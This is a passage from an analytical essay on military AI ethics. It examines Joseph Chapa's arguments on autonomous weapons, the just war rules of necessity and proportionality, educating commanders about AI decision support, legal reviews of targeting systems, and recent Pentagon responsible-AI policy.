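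The phrase "human in the loop" also misdescribes American policy. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Chapa points out that the directive does not define "appropriate" but does name the officials who decide: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review each weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Whoever authorises or uses the weapon remains responsible for obeying the law of war. Chapa found only one promise of a human in the loop in the department's strategy and policy. It appears in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and covers only nuclear weapons.

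Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, makes the same correction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), writing that officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement that does not exist. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a government symposium that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Yet in 2026 a defence official still told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

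### Three settings for an autonomous weapon

In his 2024 lecture, Chapa rejected two extreme views: that competition with China leaves no room for the just war rules, and that the rules oblige the United States to give up military AI. He proposed a middle course of asking, for each setting, whether a machine could tell military targets from civilian ones and how likely an attack would be to harm civilians as well.

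He thinks combat between aircraft is the easiest case. The sky contains few kinds of object, and American crews have for decades identified enemy aircraft too far away to see. Civilians are also unlikely to be near an enemy fighter during an air war. In July 2026, the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, a weapon for use against aerial targets. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), it detects and tracks threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

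The air case is less safe than it sounds, though Chapa's audience nodded at it. Chapa's judgment fits an air war already under way much better than its first night, when airliners may still be flying. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq to avenge Soleimani, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176. People made both decisions, so neither case shows that a machine would do worse, but both show that the sky is dangerous for civilians when fighting breaks out before the airliners have gone.

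Chapa considers ships at sea nearly as easy a case. They are large metal objects, and technology can distinguish an aircraft carrier from a cruise ship. Civilians would be at risk mainly if the two were close together, for instance in a harbour.

He then supposes that the enemy uses civilian fishing boats for military purposes. The sea and the sensors are the same, but the machine can no longer tell from a boat's appearance whether it is a lawful target. An adversary can therefore turn an easy setting into a hard one. Chapa would let machines deal with carriers and destroyers and leave the fishing boats to people.

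That works if the commander knows about the boats beforehand. If the enemy starts using them after the weapons are at sea, a weapon programmed to ignore fishing boats will miss some real threats, which is a military problem, but one programmed to attack any vessel that behaves like a warship may sink a boat crewed by fishermen, which is far worse. The test should therefore also cover how soon anyone would notice that the setting had changed and whether they could still call the weapon back.

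On land, the sensors pick up houses, railways, other civilian structures and the terrain. Chapa thinks machines might learn to find a tank among them, but with more difficulty. The danger to civilians depends on where the tank is. Soldiers on land may also surrender or lie wounded, and the law of war then protects them. Chapa's test does not mention this protection, which would make an autonomous weapon aimed at individual soldiers harder to justify than one aimed at tanks.

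He advises developing and testing autonomous weapons first where both questions are easiest to answer. He also says that no credible author wants to remove humans altogether, and that planners should look for the combination of people and machines that performs best. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) calls this goal "centaur warfighting", which combines the machine's precision with the human's situational awareness.

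### Keeping a weapon where it was needed

Chapa draws a further limit from the necessity rule. Advocates of autonomous weapons usually say that the United States needs them to deter China, or to defeat it if deterrence fails. Chapa says he understands that argument, but asks what would stop the military from using the same weapons in low-intensity conflicts in the Middle East or Africa. He would ask "necessary for what?" and confine each weapon to the setting that made it necessary.

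The argument conflates two kinds of necessity. A state may need to own a weapon to deter an enemy, but the necessity rule in war requires choosing the least harmful way to reach a particular objective. An autonomous weapon bought for the Pacific might be the least harmful choice in some African operation, and then the rule would favour using it there. Chapa's premise implies only that the military has to make the case for the weapon again in each new setting.

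The case for letting weapons choose their own targets would often be hard to make against a small armed group. In a war with China, events may move too fast for a person to approve each shot, and jamming may cut the link between operator and weapon. Against a small group with no air force, the link usually works and there is often time to wait, so a crew can watch the target and decide. Handing that decision to a machine gives up human judgment for very little benefit. Chapa doesn't make this argument explicitly, but it is probably the best reason for the limit he wants.

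Chapa relies on the self-discipline of the "national security apparatus" for enforcement, which is a weak safeguard once the weapons are in stock and troops are asking for help. His own aircraft, the Predator, is a warning. It entered service for unarmed reconnaissance and within a few years was firing missiles in countries where the United States was not openly at war. The two reviews under Directive 3000.09 do not obviously help either, because both come before a weapon reaches its users. The reviewers could approve a weapon for named settings only and require a new review before anyone used it elsewhere, but they would still be senior officials of the department that wants to use it.

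Congress could set limits by law. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. NOTUS reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require it to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The quoted phrase comes from the directive, and neither document defines it. The reporting requirement might do more good, since Congress could at least learn where the weapons were in use. None of these measures would restrict a weapon to the setting in which its use was justified.

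The Pentagon has been moving towards wider use of autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered it to update the directive by early September 2026, and Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the changes would involve. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Chapa is concerned about more than reliability, because a weapon can work perfectly in a place where nobody needed it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, adds that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had near-term deadlines for it.

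### Whether a machine may choose a person to kill

Chapa asks whether a machine can satisfy the just war rules. Many opponents of autonomous weapons think that a machine should not choose a human target even if it can satisfy those rules. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, to ban those whose effects are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would still allow most of what Chapa recommends, because in his two easy settings the machine looks for aircraft and ships. However, an attack on a crewed ship also kills people whom nobody chose individually.

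Some opponents argue from dignity, saying that a machine treats a person as a pattern in data, and that anyone about to be killed is owed a decision by someone who understands what death is. Chapa's account of liability suggests a reply, because it makes only the target's conduct relevant, not the nature of the attacker. An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider its victims one by one either. But Chapa also thinks that crews owe respect to the people they kill, and a sensor operator in his 2021 chapter says that one must respect the fact "that it's a human life you're taking". A machine can't show this respect. If it is owed to the target, and is not just good for the crew, Chapa has more in common with the dignity argument than his three settings suggest.

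The argument from responsibility is easier to answer, because one can hold the commander accountable even if, as the headline of Stanciuc's (2026) report on the UN talks puts it, "You cannot hold a machine accountable". David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has proposed that commanders turn the law-of-war checklist into weights that the machine uses and records. According to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, responsibility would then fall on "the commander who set the weights". This works for foreseeable mistakes, since a commander who knew about the fishing boats and released the weapons anyway is plainly to blame. But if the machine fails in a way nobody could have predicted, blaming the commander would be unfair, and the victims' families might have no one else to blame.

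Omand's proposal reflects a wider view that limits set before launch can be enough. The Lieber Institute describes how warships already work this way, with the commander choosing a programme for the expected threats and the system acting within it. The institute doubts that this is enough for every weapon, since a warship is slow, mostly defensive and has many people aboard for each machine. Limits set in advance can also fail when the intelligence is wrong. The 1998 missiles flew for hours towards a place where bin Laden was not, and the officer who launched them had no way to learn of the error. Such limits are most convincing when the weapon acts within minutes, in a place with few civilians. They would not have helped the children at the culvert, whom analysts had already mistaken for bombers.

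Chapa is unsure how autonomous weapons may affect their users' character. A student at the 2024 lecture asked whether sinking a ship from afar would make people apathetic. Chapa said he shared the intuition that someone further back in the chain of causes would feel less connected to the harm, and he worried about operators who "plink targets" without recognising them as human. But he recalled that outsiders had been wrong about drone crews, so he would not take a strong view. He did say that senior officers have a duty not to put young people in jobs that teach them vice, and that the military should not wait ten years to study the question.

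Chapa's caution about predictions is sensible, but the example of drone crews is a poor reason for it. He answered the "PlayStation" charge by saying that crews watch their targets for days and see what their missiles do. This kept Reaper crews close to their targets, but someone who releases a weapon to search an area may never see the target at all.

States have failed to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons, the main dispute at a five-day review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how the text was weakened overnight. Delegates replaced "protocol" with "instrument", which would have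 binding and non-binding parts. Russia then rejected the word "negotiate", and the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also dropped.

The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and Stanciuc reports that the talks will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Under the consensus rule, either country can still block a binding text.

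## AI advice to commanders and the duty to understand it

Most military AI searches images, estimates risks or drafts plans for a person who then decides, rather than firing weapons itself, so soldiers call it AI decision support. The Pentagon's Maven software, for example, finds objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports 378 AI uses across the Pentagon.

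Even with a human in the loop, people may die because of a software error if a commander acts on bad advice from an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2024) argues that the proportionality rule therefore gives armed forces a duty to teach their commanders how AI works.

### From proportionality to education

Under the proportionality rule, a commander weighs future good against future harm, so the commander is weighing predictions. Chapa borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between evidence-relative judgments, which assess an act by the evidence available at the time, and fact-relative judgments, which assess it by the facts, known or not.

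In Chapa's example, a commander can reach a justified objective by plan A or plan B. The objective is important enough to justify ten civilian deaths but not a hundred. The evidence suggests that A will kill ten and B a hundred, so the commander chooses A. For reasons nobody could have foreseen, A would actually kill a hundred and B ten.

| Plan | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | On the evidence | On the facts |
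|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | Permissible | Impermissible |
| B | 100 | 10 | Impermissible | Permissible |

(The printed article gives B the same verdicts as A, which is a slip.)

Chapa says the two kinds of judgment are linked, so we can do more than lament the result. A commander who had known the true figures would have chosen B, and ninety more people would have lived. Better evidence before a decision generally leads to less harm, provided that commanders intend to obey the rule. A commander can do little to improve the evidence at the moment of choosing, so the institution has a duty to improve it long before the battle.

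Chapa then turns to deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. A deep learning system finds patterns in training data and uses them to make predictions about new data, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. Neither its users nor its developers can predict exactly what it will produce. If it gives a commander a wrong picture of the battlefield, the commander may weigh everything conscientiously and still choose plan A. Chapa concludes that institutions must improve the systems, make them easier to explain, and educate commanders to recognise and predict failures. He says little about the engineering, which others have written about at length.

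I think the argument works for a single decision, but it doesn't follow that total harm will fall. Better forecasts also let commanders approve attacks they would once have rejected as too uncertain, and faster software lets them approve more attacks in a day.

### The bombing analogy

Chapa uses the history of bombing to show that proportionality judgments have always involved uncertainty. Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle within which half the bombs will fall. American bombers in the Second World War had a CEP of about 1,200 feet, which training and disciplined flying cut to 1,000. When 47 B-29s raided the Yawata steelworks in Japan in the summer of 1944, one of their 376 bombs hit the target area. In Vietnam, laser-guided bombs had a CEP of 25 feet, compared with up to 500 feet for dive bombing with unguided bombs.

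Half the bombs land outside the circle defined by the circular error probable (CEP), however small it is, and the CEP doesn't show where. Commanders therefore had to judge what bombs would do in real conditions. Chapa wants them to judge AI the same way, knowing when it is likely to be wrong and what its errors look like.

AI errors are harder to plan for than a bomb's inaccuracy. A bomb that misses usually lands near the target, so a planner can draw the danger area on a map. Software that misidentifies a bus as a rocket launcher may send the bomb to the wrong place. The software's error rate also depends on the images it is given. In a 2012 competition, the image-recognition network AlexNet left the right label out of its top five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, but that rate would not apply to dusty video from a drone.

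The analogy also raises a difficulty for Chapa's conclusion. People can measure a CEP by dropping bombs and seeing where they land, without understanding how the bombsight works.

### Whether commanders need to know how AI works

Chapa says commanders can use laser-guided missiles without understanding optics, but they need at least some understanding of how neural networks work. In his view, practice with an AI tool isn't enough, because people can become skilled at using it without learning what makes it fail.

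The contrast with optics is overstated. A laser-guided missile follows light reflected from the target, and cloud or smoke can block that light, so its users need to know a little about how it works. Chapa (2021) made a similar point earlier about cockpit instruments in *Trust and Tech*. When ice blocks the pitot tube, a sensor on the outside of an aircraft, the airspeed indicator may stop responding to changes in speed but still respond to changes in altitude. A pilot who doesn't know where the reading comes from may miss the fault, or notice it and react wrongly.

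That pilot needs to know the symptoms and their cause, but doesn't need a degree in fluid dynamics. For AI, the most useful equivalent is probably knowing what the training data contained. Chapa (2025), in *Legal Reviews of AI-Enabled Targeting Systems*, gives the example of a network that learns to recognise tanks from pictures taken at one time of day or against one background. It may do well in the laboratory but badly in the field. A commander who knew that every training picture showed a tank in summer would have good reason to distrust the system in snow, even without knowing how its layers work.

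Another of Chapa's examples from 2021 suggests that records of failure would be more useful than theory. Researchers trained a network to label pictures, and it labelled only 16% of the people cooking in kitchens as men, although human labellers had identified 30% as men. Chapa says the researchers knew what to look for because they were experts in machine learning. This is a reason to doubt that an officer could do the same after a short course. But the researchers found the error by comparing the network's labels with human ones, and experts can give the result of such a comparison to a commander who knows no machine learning.

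Records are also limited because they cover only the conditions that someone has tested, and war soon produces new ones. Some general education would help a commander see which changes matter. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College publication, adds that validation and past performance can support trust in software that describes the current situation, but help least with software that produces plans or predictions. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a spurious correlation.

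Predictions of civilian deaths are easier to check than plans, because investigators can often go back and count the dead. An air force that compared this count with the software's estimate after each strike would have something like a circular error probable (CEP) for its predictions. Its commanders would still need to understand probability, which *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, published in War on the Rocks, treats as more urgent for soldiers than the mathematics of neural networks.

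### Deferring to a flawed plan

People may also keep trusting a system after seeing that it is wrong. In July 2025, officers on a course at the US Army War College played a war game about the Pacific, using a planning tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Early in the game they asked it for a plan, which looked sound but ignored limits on resources. They realised this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the team nearly lost the game because of the episode.

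They call this evidence anecdotal, and one remark in one game can't show how common such deference is. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so this mistake may now be rare. Deference could still get worse as models improve, because people have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right. Lessons on neural networks probably wouldn't have helped, because the flaw concerned resources, which staff officers already know how to check.

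Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they consult the AI, and to "break models in training" so they see the failures themselves. This approach is closer to flight training than to a computer science lecture, and it probably suits Chapa's purpose better than the education he describes in the proportionality article.

### The Marine planning exercises

In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) report what happened when students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a large language model. Chapa was teaching at the college, and Sofia Cantu, an Army air defence officer, was a graduate of it. A small number of students had access to the tool in four of the college's five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year.

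Students used the tool most at the start, during mission analysis, when planners try to produce many ideas before narrowing them down. They were keener to use it outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when he was playing a logistics or information planner in the exercise. In the final and largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the tool often found that it gave them information they already had. Many struggled to get useful answers, and students often asked one another instead.

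The evidence comes from surveys and the vendor's usage data. The article gives no sample size and doesn't measure whether the tool improved the plans. People who kept using the tool in the later stages reported better answers, but Chapa and Cantu acknowledge that this group may have been self-selecting.

They treat people's use of the tool outside their specialty as a sign of where it is valuable, but that is also where users are least able to notice a mistake. The artillery officer would probably spot a wrong figure for a gun's range but might accept a wrong figure for fuel consumption. A planning team could have its logistics officer check what the artillery officer got from the model.

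Chapa and Cantu instead recommend training, coaching, ready-made prompts and a redesigned planning team. The team would have to use AI output at set points, such as the first mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and the assessment of risk. This looks odd given Chapa's warnings about overconfidence, which he repeats in his latest book, *AI For The Rest of Us* (2026). The publisher's description compares the fog of war to the mist that rises from a waterfall, because commanders will have too much data rather than too little. It presents AI as only a potential solution, because AI could help commanders make sense of the data but unwise use can lead to "overconfidence and unintended consequences".

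Compulsory checkpoints can be consistent with this warning if the team does its own analysis first. Chapa and Cantu suggest that planners compare their analysis with the AI's, which requires them to have done their own. At the War College, the officers instead started from the AI's plan. A checkpoint should also let the team reject the AI's output without having to justify that decision more than it would have to justify accepting it.

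The Pentagon's incentives make that harder. In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered a funding review for exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. It will also fund AI projects mainly according to how much people use them and how they affect the mission. A college that has to show its students are using AI may count their prompts, which is easier than checking whether their plans improved.

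### Who is to blame for a wrong answer

A trained commander might approve a strike because the software estimates that five civilians are near the target, when there are actually fifty. Chapa says that evidence-relative judgment is the right way to decide whether to blame someone. If engineers had tested the software in similar conditions and nothing about the estimate looked wrong, the commander is not to blame. The strike still wronged the people it killed, as in Chapa's case of the mistaken patrol in Vietnam, and the state arguably owes their families an explanation and compensation.

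If senior officials sent the software to a theatre where nobody had tested it, they deserve much of the blame. This is a strength of Chapa's argument, because it makes the institution answerable for failures that occurred months before the strike. A commander who ignored a known fault is to blame in the ordinary way.

Training makes commanders more accountable because they could have noticed more, but this is fair only if they have the time and information to use what they learned. In *AI-Augmented Targeting and Reining in the Law of the Horse*, Lin argues that commanders are highly likely to rely on machine outputs when deciding whether to use force, and that this reliance may be unavoidable. According to the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, AI increasingly informs or speeds up target selection and estimates of collateral harm in counterfire (shelling the enemy's artillery).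 A commander who gets both from software and has a minute to decide has little independent evidence to check them against, so whoever set that pace should share the blame for any mistake.

### Legal review of targeting systems

Chapa's article on legal reviews proposes a limit that doesn't depend on what the commander notices. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States did not ratify the protocol but carries out similar reviews. Its lawyers ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a banned class. They don't consider who the enemy is, so a weapon that passes can lawfully be used against any enemy, provided its users obey the other rules.

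Chapa wants them to ask that question about AI-enabled targeting systems, meaning any AI that a military can use in targeting, whether or not it is aboard an autonomous weapon. He makes the same "necessary for what?" argument as he does about autonomous weapons, and reads the legal principle of military necessity as a limit as well as a permission. If a state needs AI targeting only to match the speed of an enemy that has it, the review should permit the system only against such an enemy. Elsewhere Chapa leaves this kind of limit to the military's self-discipline, so a legal condition would be a clear improvement.

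However, he words the condition in two ways. In the introduction, AI targeting is lawful only against adversaries who use it themselves, but in the conclusion it is lawful only against those "of sufficient military capability". A strong army without AI would meet only the second condition, while a militia with AI-guided drones might meet only the first. The first wording follows better from an argument about matching the enemy's speed.

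Chapa considers the objection that no weapon is strictly necessary, because a state could always develop another. In the 1970s, for example, the Air Force could have chosen the YF-17 fighter over the YF-16. He replies that the two aircraft didn't differ in the unnecessary suffering they might cause, whereas AI may cause more through unpredictable errors. His reply is plausible, but it depends on AI making worse errors than the people it replaces. Chapa accepts that deep learning may recognise targets more accurately. If tests confirmed this, necessity could favour using it against weak enemies as well.

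He compares his proposal to the way states reserve nuclear weapons for the gravest circumstances. Fear of retaliation explains much of that restraint, and a weak enemy can't threaten to retaliate in kind against AI targeting.

Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* suggests that Lavender and Gospel, two systems Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed an Article 36 review. On this account, the problem was less their design than their use and the speed and scale at which they produced targets. Chapa's condition would probably have ruled them out in Gaza, because Israel did not need them to keep up with an enemy's AI. But in a war between two states with such systems, the condition would not limit how many targets an officer could approve in an hour.

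### The ethics post and Pentagon policy

Chapa held the Air Force's AI ethics post, in the office of its chief data and AI officer, until 2024. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Wash100's *DOD Releases Memorandum on Responsible AI; Kathleen Hicks Quoted* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" is closest to Chapa's concern, because it requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. A 2021 memo added six tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. According to GAO, one of the first that the department completed was appointing responsible-AI leads across its components.

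Chapa argued for education before he took the post. In 2021 he urged the Pentagon to buy commercial online courses rather than wait to develop its own. He compared the Pentagon to the Army Air Corps, which neglected instrument flying between the wars although the airlines were already teaching it. In 1941, a trainee who asked about the instruments was told that they were "for airline pilots". In the proportionality article, which he published in the year he left the post, Chapa presented such education as a moral duty.

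Since then, the organisation meant to support such work has struggled. The Pentagon's Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report. Air Force officials told the auditors that they had trouble getting practices from other parts of the department during those months, while they were building their own governance system. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed to clarify the council's role and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

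GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some at an early stage. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in service. Ten projects can't represent the whole department, but the last answer is worrying because commanders can't learn from failures that nobody records. In September 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the programme, still stated on its public web page *Responsible AI* that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the ethical principles.

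In the January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI". He rejected "utopian idealism", barred models with ideological "tuning" and ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the memo never mentions the ethical use of AI, though it doesn't explicitly rescind the preference for human control. In October the Pentagon followed the memo with guidance on buying "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral AI, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

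Hegseth also wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. What commanders learn about one model's failures may therefore soon be out of date. The general education Chapa recommends would stay useful for longer, so this policy strengthens his case for it. But that education can't teach them how a new model behaves in a particular theatre, and testers would have at most a month to find out.
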